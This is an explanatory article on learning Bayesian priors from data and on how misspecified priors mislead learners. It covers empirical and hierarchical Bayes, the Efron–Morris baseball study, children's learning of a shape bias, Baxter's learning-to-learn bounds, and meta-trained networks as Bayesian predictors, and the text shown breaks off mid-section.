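# Learning a prior over hypotheses from data, and what happens when the prior is wrong

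## What is a prior over hypotheses, and in what ways can it be wrong?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a set of probabilities that expresses how plausible each hypothesis is before a learner has seen the data. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible observations. "This coin lands heads nine times in ten" is a hypothesis, and so is a weather model that gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Data raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lower that of the others. If the data are plentiful and bear directly on the question, the prior usually soon stops mattering. It matters a great deal when data are scarce, or when the question concerns cases unlike the ones in the data, because many hypotheses can then fit the data and still make different predictions.

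Statisticians traditionally choose a prior by hand, from expert opinion or for mathematical convenience, but they can also learn one from data. A researcher who has studied many similar problems can use them to estimate which hypotheses tend to be true, and engineers get a comparable effect by training one neural network on many tasks. In 2020, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), suggested training a model on people's judgments of what is plausible, so that it extrapolates beyond its data as they would.

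### Bayes' rule and the predictive average

Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis and $D$ for the data. The prior $P(h)$ is the probability of $h$ before the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to the data that the learner in fact observed. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of $h$ after the data:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

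The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. To forecast a new observation $x$, the learner does not have to pick a winner. It averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability, and the result is the predictive distribution:

$$P(x \mid D) = \sum_{h} P(x \mid h, D)\,P(h \mid D)$$

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the same procedure one observation at a time. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights. The posterior after one coin toss is therefore the prior for the next.

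Suppose a coin is either fair, with a 0.5 chance of heads, or biased, with a 0.9 chance. It lands heads five times in a row. The likelihood is $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$ for the biased coin and $0.5^5 \approx 0.031$ for the fair one, so the data favour the biased coin by about 19 to 1. A learner with a 1% prior on the biased coin starts with odds of 1 to 99 on the biased coin. These become about 19 to 99, a posterior of about 16%, and the forecast for another head is $0.16 \times 0.9 + 0.84 \times 0.5$, or about 0.56. A learner who starts at 50% ends at about 95% and forecasts 0.88. Both learners applied the same rule correctly to the same tosses, so the difference between their forecasts comes entirely from their priors. Five more heads would narrow that difference, with forecasts of about 0.81 and 0.90.

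### Inductive bias as an implicit prior

Many learning methods have no explicit prior. A programmer who trains a neural network chooses an architecture and a training procedure but never specifies how plausible each hypothesis is. The method still has an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some hypotheses rather than others that fit the data equally well. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this bias in Bayesian terms, as assumptions about the unknown function held before any observation.

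Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured such a bias directly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They studied functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output, training networks on 64 of the 128 possible input patterns and testing them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions agree with all 64 training cases, and together they cover every possible set of answers on the test cases. A learner that picks among them uniformly at random therefore does no better than chance. The networks did much better when the target function was simple, so something other than the data must have influenced which functions they learned.

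The team estimated a network's prior over functions by drawing its weights at random 100 million times and recording how often each function came up. Functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, came up exponentially more often than functions with long ones. The likelihood here is 1 for a function that fits all the training cases and 0 for any other, so the posterior over the functions that fit is the prior rescaled to sum to 1.

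Earlier work had reported the same preference for simplicity but could not vary it, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution while keeping the architecture and the data the same. Errors on simple targets rose sharply. The weakened bias still gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the probability of an average function, but this was too little to offset the number of complex functions, which doubles with every extra bit of description. The experiment used small networks and a toy class of functions, and training by gradient descent only approximates the Bayesian posterior. Within those limits, it is good evidence that the implicit prior, including its exact strength, governs what a network does on unseen cases.

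This kind of bias can favor some hypotheses without ruling any out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a flexible set of hypotheses combined with a mild preference for the simpler ones that fit. A preference for simplicity doesn't always help, though. All of the networks performed poorly on very complex targets, and no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible target, a result known as "no free lunch".

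### Universal priors

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior broad enough to cope with any pattern that a computer could generate. Take the observations to be a string of zeros and ones, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that a prior gives to the string $x$ once its hypotheses have been averaged. A prior $P$ is universal if for every computable prior $Q$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

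$$P(x) \ge c\,Q(x) \quad \text{for all finite strings } x.$$

"Computable" means that some program can calculate the probabilities. The constant can depend on $Q$ but not on the string, so for each computable $Q$, a universal prior gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that $Q$ gives it.

Such a prior is easy to construct in theory. A weighted average of all the computable priors $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ works, provided that every weight $w_i$ is positive and the weights sum to at most 1. The average is at least $w_i Q_i(x)$, because that is one of its terms and none of the others is negative, so the constant is the weight $w_i$. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that Solomonoff's construction, which feeds random coin flips to a universal computer and uses the distribution of its output, yields the same class of priors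 as these weighted averages. (The proof uses a slightly wider class than the computable priors, which also includes priors whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.) The paper also shows that some priors satisfy the inequality but come from neither construction, so universality is a weaker property than preferring short programs.

The inequality limits how badly a universal prior can do. Forecasts are often scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. The total log loss of a universal prior never exceeds that of $Q$ by more than $-\log c$, however long the string. In Solomonoff's construction, if the code for $Q$ takes 1,000 bits, $c$ is about $2^{-1000}$. The bound then allows up to 1,000 bits of extra loss, as much as from guessing 1,000 fair coin tosses, so it is of little use to someone with only a few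 hundred observations.

Sterkenburg traces a further obstacle to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a string by writing down, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The string is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can be universal, and anything that runs on a real machine is at best an approximation. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer, which is roughly the choice of programming language. For a given string, two universal priors can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the computers chosen. Sterkenburg concludes that every practical learning method carries restrictive assumptions, and that researchers do better to study those assumptions than to pursue universality. That seems right for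 the finite data available in practice.

### Three faults

A prior can be wrong because it misrepresents its owner's beliefs, but it can also represent them accurately and still forecast badly. On the subjectivist view, which Sterkenburg describes as the Bayesian establishment's, only the first makes a prior wrong, because rationality requires only that people's degrees of belief cohere and that they update them by Bayes' rule. Priors routinely misrepresent beliefs. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that nobody has the time to state the infinitely many probabilities in a full prior, so analysts use convenient stand-ins.

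*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies an external standard, under which a prior is misspecified if it differs from the distribution that actually generated the unknown quantity. Taken strictly, this standard makes almost every prior wrong. If a coin is biased, for example, the "true prior" puts all its weight on that fact, and any prior that allows for other possibilities is misspecified. It is more useful to distinguish three ways the learner's assumptions can fail, since each has a different remedy.

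The mildest error is to give the truth too little weight. The learner who gave the biased coin a probability of 1% made this error if the coin was in fact biased, and more tosses would have corrected it. In *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), the prior over the properties of the heart and blood vessels comes from a healthy population, while real patients are often ill. According to the paper, the mismatch is insignificant if the prior covers the real population, or if each measurement is very informative. The second condition is sufficient only if the prior gives the true value a nonzero probability, because no measurement can raise a probability of zero.

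A prior can also be wrong by giving the truth zero weight. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no data can raise that weight above zero. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates what can happen next with a coin. The learner considers only a 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of heads, with equal prior weight, but the coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally bad. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, a split of 55 to 45 or wider occurs more than a third of the time, and the learner then has odds of at least a million to one in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. More tosses do not fix this, but adding the fair coin to the hypotheses would.

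A learner can also have a good prior but a likelihood that misdescribes how the data arise. In the earlier example, the coin is either fair or has a 0.9 probability of heads, with even prior odds. If an assistant tosses it out of sight and reports only the heads, five reported heads are certain whichever coin it is, so the posterior should stay at 50%. A learner who assumes that the assistant reports every toss will instead reach 95% for the biased coin, and 99.7% after ten reported heads. Adjusting the prior or adding coins with other biases does not correct this error, because every hypothesis includes the same wrong assumption about how tosses are reported.

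Jewson defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters would generate data distributed like the real data. This definition covers both a missing true hypothesis and a wrong likelihood. There is no mathematical difference between the two, and a sufficiently rich set of hypotheses (one that included "the assistant reports only heads") would reduce either to a question of how much prior weight each hypothesis gets. In practice, it helps to know whether a learner lacks the true hypothesis or has a wrong model of how its evidence was produced. Jewson also notes that in models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, while a misspecified model generally stays misspecified.

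### Two senses of "learned prior"

The phrase "learned prior" can mean two things. The first is a prior fitted to earlier tasks. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2019) gives the example of a network that has to recognise one particular face. A tiny fraction of the network's possible weight settings are face classifiers, such as ones for Mary, for Joe or for smiling faces. The objective prior is Baxter's term for the distribution from which such tasks actually come. The usual practice of starting from random weights ignores this distribution, since random weights almost never behave like any kind of face classifier. Baxter argues that a learner that knew the objective prior could nearly rule out every other person after one photograph, whereas with the usual prior it would need thousands of examples. A learner that does not know the objective prior can estimate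 it from many face-recognition tasks.

The other is a prior copied from people's judgments of plausibility, which is what Christiano has in mind. The target is what Baxter would call a subjective prior, meaning what people believe, or would believe on reflection, before they see the data. The two kinds of prior can differ even for a coin. Someone who has examined a thousand coins from a bank and found one biased would fit a prior of 0.1% that the next coin is biased. If the next coin comes out of a conjuror's pocket, most people would give a far higher figure, because they know that conjurors may use biased coins. People also have superstitions about coins, and a copied prior would include those.

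We can test whether a fitted prior is accurate by using more tasks from the same source, though the results are weak evidence of its accuracy on tasks from elsewhere. Testing a copied prior requires asking people again. If it agrees with their answers, the copy is faithful, but the people could still be wrong.

### The regress of priors

To learn a prior from earlier tasks, a learner needs a set of candidate priors and some initial weighting of them, which statisticians call a hyperprior. Bayes' rule then works one level up. If $\pi$ is a candidate prior and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the hypotheses that turned out to be true in $n$ earlier tasks, then

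$$P(\pi \mid h_1, \dots, h_n) \propto P(\pi) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(h_i \mid \pi).$$

The hyperprior $P(\pi)$ now plays the role that the prior did, so one can ask where it came from. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, discuss this regress in children's word learning. Children tend to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape, and laboratory training can make this tendency appear earlier, which suggests that they learn it. But children can learn such a constraint only if something already constrains their learning. Kemp et al. conclude that some constraints must be innate and that children can learn the rest from experience.

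The prior a learner infers from data can depend heavily on the assumptions at the top level. Suppose a learner has examined ten earlier coins, found one biased, and considers only two candidate priors, that 1% of coins are biased or that 50% are. If it starts with even weights on the two, the posterior probability of the 1% candidate is about 90%, and the learned prior for the next coin, averaged over both, is about 5.7%. A second learner, who treats every proportion from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gets 16.7% from the same ten coins. After a hundred coins, ten of them biased, the second learner's estimate is 10.8%, close to the observed share. The first learner's estimate is now about 1%, with odds of about five billion to one in favor of that candidate, because 1% fits the data better than 50% does. The first learner has become confident in the wrong prior because its candidates did not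 include the true proportion.

Baxter's result requires that the true prior be among the candidates. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), his treatment of the same problem in terms of sets of hypotheses, also holds only under restrictions on which sets are available. The regress is therefore real, but the second learner shows why it need not prevent learning. A broad hyperprior does little harm once there are enough earlier tasks, because every task provides evidence about the same upper-level question. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) says that hierarchical models have a "blessing of abstraction" that helps explain how people learn so much from so little. A universal prior at the top would exclude no computable candidate. But its weights would still depend on the choice of programming language, and no program could compute its forecasts exactly,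 so whoever builds a working learner has to choose a narrower starting point by hand.

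## How is a prior learned from earlier data?

A learner rarely knows which hypothesis was true in each earlier task, so it usually can't learn a prior just by counting how often each hypothesis was true. Someone who has tossed a thousand coins five times each knows how the tosses came out, but not which coins were biased. Empirical Bayes picks the single prior that best accounts for all the results together. Hierarchical Bayes keeps a distribution over possible priors and updates it using the results.

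### Empirical Bayes

Take the coins that are either fair or have a 0.9 chance of heads, and let $w$ be the unknown share of biased ones. A coin from this supply lands heads five times in a row with probability

$$P(\text{five heads}) = 0.590\,w + 0.031\,(1-w).$$

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 earlier coins landed heads all five times. In the usual form of empirical Bayes, the learner chooses the $w$ that makes the pooled results most probable. Here that $w$ is about 5.1%, the value at which the formula gives 0.06. (A learner using each coin's exact number of heads would get a slightly more precise estimate.) About 30 of the 60 coins would then be biased, and the other 30 would be fair coins that landed heads every time by chance. So if the next coin also lands heads five times, the posterior probability that it is biased is about 51%, and the forecast for another head is 0.70.

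The statistician Herbert Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, took a route in 1956 that requires no assumption about the shape of the prior. Suppose each driver insured by a company has claims at some steady average rate $\lambda$, so that the number of claims in a year, $x$, follows a Poisson distribution. The best estimate of a driver's rate is the posterior average of $\lambda$, which is the sum of $\lambda\,P(x \mid \lambda)\,P(\lambda)$ over all rates, divided by $P(x)$. For a Poisson count, $\lambda\,P(x \mid \lambda)$ equals $(x+1)\,P(x+1 \mid \lambda)$, so the estimate simplifies to

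$$E[\lambda \mid x] = (x+1)\,\frac{P(x+1)}{P(x)}.$$

The unknown prior has dropped out, leaving only the share of drivers with $x$ claims and the share with $x+1$, both of which the company can count. If 800 of 1,000 drivers made no claims, 150 made one, 40 made two and 10 made three, a driver with no claims has an estimated rate of 150/800, or about 0.19 a year, whereas that driver's own record would suggest zero. The method is weak for drivers with the most claims. Nobody made four, so the formula estimates a rate of zero for those who made three.

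Knowing the prior can make estimates much more accurate. In one of Robbins's examples, the true rates average 10 with a variance of 1. The Bayes estimate has one eleventh of the expected squared error of the raw count, because nearly all the variation between counts is due to chance.

### The baseball study

In the best-known test of the idea, described in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente because he was an exceptionally good hitter and they expected an extreme case to be hard for their method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

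Their method treats the players' true abilities as draws from a bell-shaped prior with mean $M$ and variance $A$. Player $i$'s early average $z_i$ equals his true ability plus luck, and the luck has variance $\sigma^2$. With a known prior, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

$$\hat\mu_i = M + \frac{A}{A+\sigma^2}\,(z_i - M),$$

which moves every player's average toward the common mean. The fraction is close to 1 if players differ much more than luck would make them appear to, and close to 0 if luck explains most of the differences. Empirical Bayes fills in the unknowns from the data. It replaces $M$ with the average of the 18 early results, $\bar z$, and the fraction with $1 - (N-3)\sigma^2/S$, where $N$ is the number of players and $S$ is the sum of their squared distances from $\bar z$.

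*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, applies this formula directly to the batting averages. The mean is 0.265, so $\sigma^2$ is $0.265 \times 0.735 / 45$, or about 0.0043. Luck alone would make $S$ about 0.074, and its actual value is about 0.083, so the early averages contain little evidence that the players differ. The fraction is about 0.21, and Clemente's estimate is therefore $0.265 + 0.21 \times 0.135$, or about 0.294.

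| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

Efron and Morris did the calculation on a transformed scale that makes the effect of luck about equal for all players. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinking improved the estimate for 15 of the 18 players and made it worse for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Eighteen players is a small sample, but Efron and Morris state that the three data sets in their paper were the only ones they considered, which makes it less likely that they picked a flattering example.

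The method works even if the players' abilities don't follow a bell curve. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that an estimator of this kind has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages whatever the true values are, provided that the errors are normal with a known variance and there are at least three quantities to estimate (four if the common mean is also estimated). The guarantee covers only the total, so individual estimates can get worse. The textbook chapter reports a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Shrinking toward zero cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. A simple safeguard is to limit how far any estimate can move. A limit of one standard deviation of luck, 0.066, gives Clemente an estimate of 0.334, much closer to his later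 average, and loses only about a tenth of the overall gain.

In the baseball data, every player had the same number of at-bats. Efron and Morris also analysed rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes differed. The city with the highest rate had 29% more cases than expected for the ages of its residents, but its sample was so small that the standard error was 30 percentage points. The learned prior lowered the estimate for that city to 3.5%, and its rank from first to twelfth. The second city's excess of 21% had a standard error of about 4 points and fell only to 19%. A learned prior therefore has the most influence on the tasks with the least data, so an error in the prior would do the most harm to those tasks.

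### Hierarchical Bayes

A single best-fitting prior can be badly wrong when there are few earlier tasks. Suppose the learner has tossed only 20 coins and none landed heads five times. If the true share of biased coins is 5.1%, this result occurs 29% of the time. These results are most probable when $w$ is zero, so empirical Bayes gives biased coins zero weight, and no later run of heads can raise that weight.

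Hierarchical Bayes avoids this by updating a hyperprior over $w$. If the hyperprior is uniform from 0 to 100%, the posterior mean of $w$ after the same 20 coins is 7.9%. Five heads from the next coin then raise the probability that it is biased to 62%, whereas under empirical Bayes that probability stays at zero. With 1,000 earlier coins, the two methods would nearly agree, because the posterior over $w$ would be narrow.

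The two methods can give similar estimates but different amounts of uncertainty. The textbook chapter gives a correction for the uncertainty in an estimated prior. With as few players as in the baseball data, the correction makes the 95% interval about 60% longer for a player as far above average as Clemente, and leaves it unchanged for an average player. A hierarchical analysis with a flat hyperprior gives exactly the same correction.

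Kemp and colleagues use hierarchical Bayes to explain how people learn overhypotheses, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for general knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses are plausible. In Goodman's example, a person empties several bags of marbles and finds that each is either all black or all white. After drawing one black marble from a new bag, the person will expect the rest to be black too, although one marble would be weak evidence without the earlier bags.

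In their model, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. The proportions come from a prior with two settings: $\beta$, the average proportion of black across all bags, and $\alpha$, which is small if each bag tends to be uniform and large if every bag has about the same mixture. For given settings, the probability that the next marble from a new bag is black, after one black marble, is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

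With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the probability that the next marble is black is 0.75. If $\alpha$ falls to 0.02, it is 0.99. If $\alpha$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.25, it is only 0.29, because the bag is then probably mixed and one black marble changes the forecast little. The model starts with a hyperprior over both settings and averages its forecast over their posterior. After ten all-white and ten all-black bags, its forecast for the new bag was 0.99. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed at their prior means, the forecast was 0.75 and would have been the same whatever the earlier bags contained.

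The model also predicts that a learner limited to 64 marbles from uniform bags will discover that bags are uniform most quickly by drawing two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals a lot about those two but little about bags in general. Drawing one from each of 64 bags gives no information about uniformity, because testing for it requires comparing at least two marbles from the same bag.

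### Learning to name objects by shape

Children face a similar problem when they learn a word. A child who hears "cup" for one object has to work out whether the word applies to other things of the same shape, colour or material. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) found that laboratory training led children to prefer shape at a younger age than usual.

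Researchers taught four invented names, such as "zup" and "dax", to eight 17-month-olds in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name covered two objects with the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. Eight other children had no training. In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a training object, named it and asked the child to find another among three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time and untrained children 36%, close to the 33% expected by chance. In the crucial test a week later, which used names and objects new to all the children, trained children still chose by shape 70% of the time, against 34% for untrained children. Parents reported that the trained children had also learned an average of 41 new object names outside the laboratory over the eight weeks, while the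 untrained children had learned 14.

The study might have led those parents to do more teaching at home, so a second experiment gave three groups of eight children similar laboratory visits. Children trained as before chose by shape on 65% of the trials with new names and objects. When two of the training categories shared a colour and two shared a texture, children chose by shape on 34%. This is good evidence that the consistency of the examples produced the bias, though the groups were small.

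The third group's results fit the hierarchical model less well. These children played with the same pairs of identically shaped objects but never heard names for them. They learned that shape mattered for those objects but chose by shape only 32% of the time with new ones. The model predicts that they would also learn the general bias if they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have realised this without a shared name. Alternatively, names may play a special part in learning that the model leaves out. The experiment therefore supports the claim that children can learn a prior from a few examples, but not the model's full account of how they do it.

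In the lecture slides *Hierarchical models and learning to learn*, Kirby has a hunch that learned biases of this kind are widespread in language. One example is the expectation that different words have different meanings, which develops over time and is weaker in bilingual children. This fits a learned prior, since bilingual children regularly hear two words for the same thing.

### How many tasks are enough?

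Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, defines learning to learn as the ability to learn new tasks after seeing enough examples of enough earlier ones. His main theorem quantifies how many tasks and examples are enough. He represents a learner's bias as a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses the learner considers. The learner chooses from a family of candidate spaces. It draws $n$ tasks at random from a fixed distribution over tasks, which Baxter calls the environment, and $m$ examples of each task.

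For a candidate space $\mathcal H$, find the hypothesis in it with the lowest error on each training task's examples, and let $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal H)$ be the average of those lowest errors. Let $\mathrm{er}(\mathcal H)$ be the lowest true error that a hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ can achieve on a task, averaged over the whole environment. Baxter proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate space satisfies

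$$\mathrm{er}(\mathcal H) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal H) + \varepsilon$$

as long as

$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_1}{\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \frac{256}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_2}{\delta},$$

with both numbers at least $64/\varepsilon^2$. The slack $\varepsilon$ is how much worse a space may be on new tasks than it looked in training, and $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky sample. $C_1$ counts how many candidate spaces differ noticeably in the tasks they can handle. $C_2$ counts the noticeably different ways to pick one space and then one hypothesis from it for each of the $n$ tasks. Because $n$ divides the second expression, the number of examples needed per task falls as tasks are added, provided that $\ln C_2$ grows more slowly than $n$.

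Taken literally, these requirements are enormous. With 1,000 candidate spaces, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first condition can call for about 307,000 tasks. Efron and Morris needed only 18 because they assumed a bell-shaped prior with two unknown settings, whereas Baxter's theorem holds for every possible environment, including the worst. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how the requirements scale. For a neural network that learns features shared by all its tasks, the number of examples per task grows in proportion to

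$$a + \frac{b}{n},$$

where $a$ reflects the difficulty of a task once the right features are known and $b$ the difficulty of finding them. If $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 10,000, this is 10,100 for one task, 200 for a hundred tasks and 110 for a thousand.

In his Bayesian paper, Baxter warns that an upper bound of this form doesn't prove that learning tasks together helps, because learning them separately might need fewer examples than its own upper bound suggests. His later analysis gives a matching lower bound for networks with yes-or-no features. He also cites an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked, unchanged, for learning 2,600 others.

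PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", apply to priors rather than to hypothesis spaces, so they take account of degrees of preference. Let $\pi$ be a prior chosen before the $m$ examples of a task are seen, and $\rho$ any distribution over hypotheses chosen afterwards. For errors between 0 and 1, a standard version states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

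$$\mathrm{er}(\rho) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The left side is the expected error of a hypothesis drawn from $\rho$ on new cases, and the first term on the right is its error on the examples. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $\pi$ when $\rho$ is the true distribution, so it measures how far the data moved the learner from its prior. With 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.23 for a divergence of 5 and 0.53 for a divergence of 50. A prior learned from related tasks tightens the bound by being closer to $\rho$. Bounds for learning the prior itself average this expression over the earlier tasks and add a second penalty. That penalty shrinks as tasks accumulate and grows with the distance between the learned distribution over priors and the hyperprior.

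### When the new task comes from elsewhere

All of these methods assume that the new task comes from the same source as the old ones. For hierarchical Bayes, a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability is enough. It means that reordering the tasks would not change any probability the learner assigns before seeing the data.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what the learner knows as well as on the tasks. The 18 players are exchangeable to someone who has only seen their first 45 at-bats. But baseball fans in 1970 knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an unusually good hitter, so they would have been wrong to shrink his average toward that of ordinary players. The textbook chapter calls this problem "Which others?", meaning which other cases a learner should use to judge the current one.

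One answer is to use known differences between the tasks. The chapter describes 157 healthy volunteers who took a test of kidney function, which declines with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while a line fitted to all the volunteers' scores against age gives −1.46 at 55. If the measurement error has a variance of 1, shrinking this person's score toward the line gives about −0.45. This method requires only that the volunteers' deviations from the line be exchangeable, not the volunteers themselves.

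A learner can also work out the groups from the data. Kemp and colleagues extended their model to sort categories into kinds and learn a separate prior for each. They did not specify the number of kinds in advance. From two categories of solid objects and two of non-solid substances, the model learned to extend names by shape for solids and by material for substances. This helps only if the new task resembles one of the kinds already seen.

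A learner can test whether the prior applies to a new source by checking several results from it. The prior learned from 1,000 coins implies that about 6% of new coins will land heads on all five flips. If six of the first 20 coins from a conjuror do so, the learner should suspect that the prior doesn't apply to the conjuror's coins, because a result like this would occur less than once in a thousand times if it did. A single such coin would not be enough evidence, because some coins would land heads on all five flips even if the prior applied.

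Baxter's guarantee is limited even for tasks from the same environment, because it concerns an average over tasks. If the average lowest error is 5%, at most a tenth of tasks can have a lowest error of 50% or more, but the theorem doesn't identify which ones. It gives no guarantee for tasks from another environment.

### Using the same data twice

A learner can also go wrong by fitting a prior to some data and then applying it to the same data as if the prior had been chosen independently. In the extreme case, the learner has seen only one coin, which landed heads on all five tosses. That result is most probable if 100% of coins are biased, so the learner takes 100% as the prior. The posterior is then also 100%, and the learner is certain after five tosses that the coin is biased.

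A hierarchical learner with a flat hyperprior starts with an average share of 50% and ends at 95%, because it updates on the five heads once, at both levels together. If it first used those heads to raise its estimate of the share to 65%, and then updated on them again with 65% as the prior, it would reach 97%, with the extra confidence coming entirely from counting the same tosses twice.

Using a task's own data to fit its prior has little effect when there are many tasks, since each contributes little to the fit. It can even help. The baseball formula estimates each player's prior from every player's early average, including his own, and the textbook chapter notes that including it improves the accuracy of his estimate. The James–Stein guarantee still holds because the theorem allows for this overlap, but the PAC-Bayes bound above does not. A prior fitted to a task's own examples could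 match $\rho$ exactly, making the divergence zero however badly the learner had overfitted. The simplest remedy is to leave out each task in turn, fit the prior to the others and test it on the one left out.

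## What prior does a network trained on many tasks learn?

Empirical and hierarchical Bayes represent the learned prior explicitly, for example as the share of coins that are biased. A neural network can learn a prior without anyone specifying it. In meta-learning, engineers train a network on many small prediction tasks so that it learns to make predictions from a new task's data. Its predictions tend to match those of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the mix of tasks used in training.

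Suppose engineers simulate a million coins, of which 1% have a 0.9 chance of heads and the rest are fair. They train a network to forecast each coin's sixth toss from its first five. About 5,900 of the biased coins and 30,900 of the fair ones land heads five times in a row. Of these 36,800 coins, 56% land heads again, so a forecast of 0.56 gives the network its lowest log loss on them. The earlier learner with a 1% prior on the biased coin makes the same forecast. The network learns to make it without being told which coins are biased, or how many. If the engineers had made half the coins biased, the same training would have led the network to forecast 0.88 after five heads.

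### Why the best forecast is the Bayesian one

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, give a short proof that this holds for any mix of tasks. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that a training task has $h$ as its true hypothesis. Each training step draws a hypothesis $h$, then some data $D$ and one further observation $x$ from $h$, and scores the network's forecast $q(x \mid D)$ by log loss. The average loss is

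$$L(q) = \sum_{h,D,x} P(h)\,P(D \mid h)\,P(x \mid h, D)\,\bigl[-\log q(x \mid D)\bigr].$$

The network never receives $h$, so its forecast is the same whichever hypothesis produced the data, and we can sum over the hypotheses first. By Bayes' rule, that sum turns the three probabilities into $P(D)\,P(x \mid D)$, where $P(x \mid D)$ is the predictive distribution. Subtracting the loss of the predictive distribution itself leaves

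$$L(q) - L(P) = \sum_{D} P(D)\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid D)\bigr).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Bayesian forecast with the task distribution as its prior therefore has the lowest possible loss. The same argument applies when each observation has an input, such as a patient's age, and the network also receives the input of the new case. If the network is trained on squared error instead, the optimal output is the mean of the predictive distribution.

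The proof describes the best possible forecaster, and training may produce a worse one. A real network may be too small to represent the Bayesian forecasts. Training may also stop at a poor setting of the weights, or use too few tasks. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, call the total shortfall the amortization error. (To amortize inference is to do the expensive work once, during training, so that each later forecast is cheap.)

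The proof also leaves some forecasts undetermined. The formula weights each data set by $P(D)$, so forecasts after data that never occur in training don't affect the loss. For example, a network trained only on fair coins learns to forecast 0.5 after ten heads in a row, because about 1,000 in every million fair coins produce that run. It makes the same forecast even if the coin is biased. A hundred heads in a row would never come up in training, so the forecast after that run depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

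### Do trained networks reach the Bayesian answer?

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on problems simple enough that they could compute the exact Bayesian answer. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a coin or the next draw from a bell curve with unknown settings. The other four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the team trained ten recurrent networks, which process observations one at a time and carry an internal state forward.

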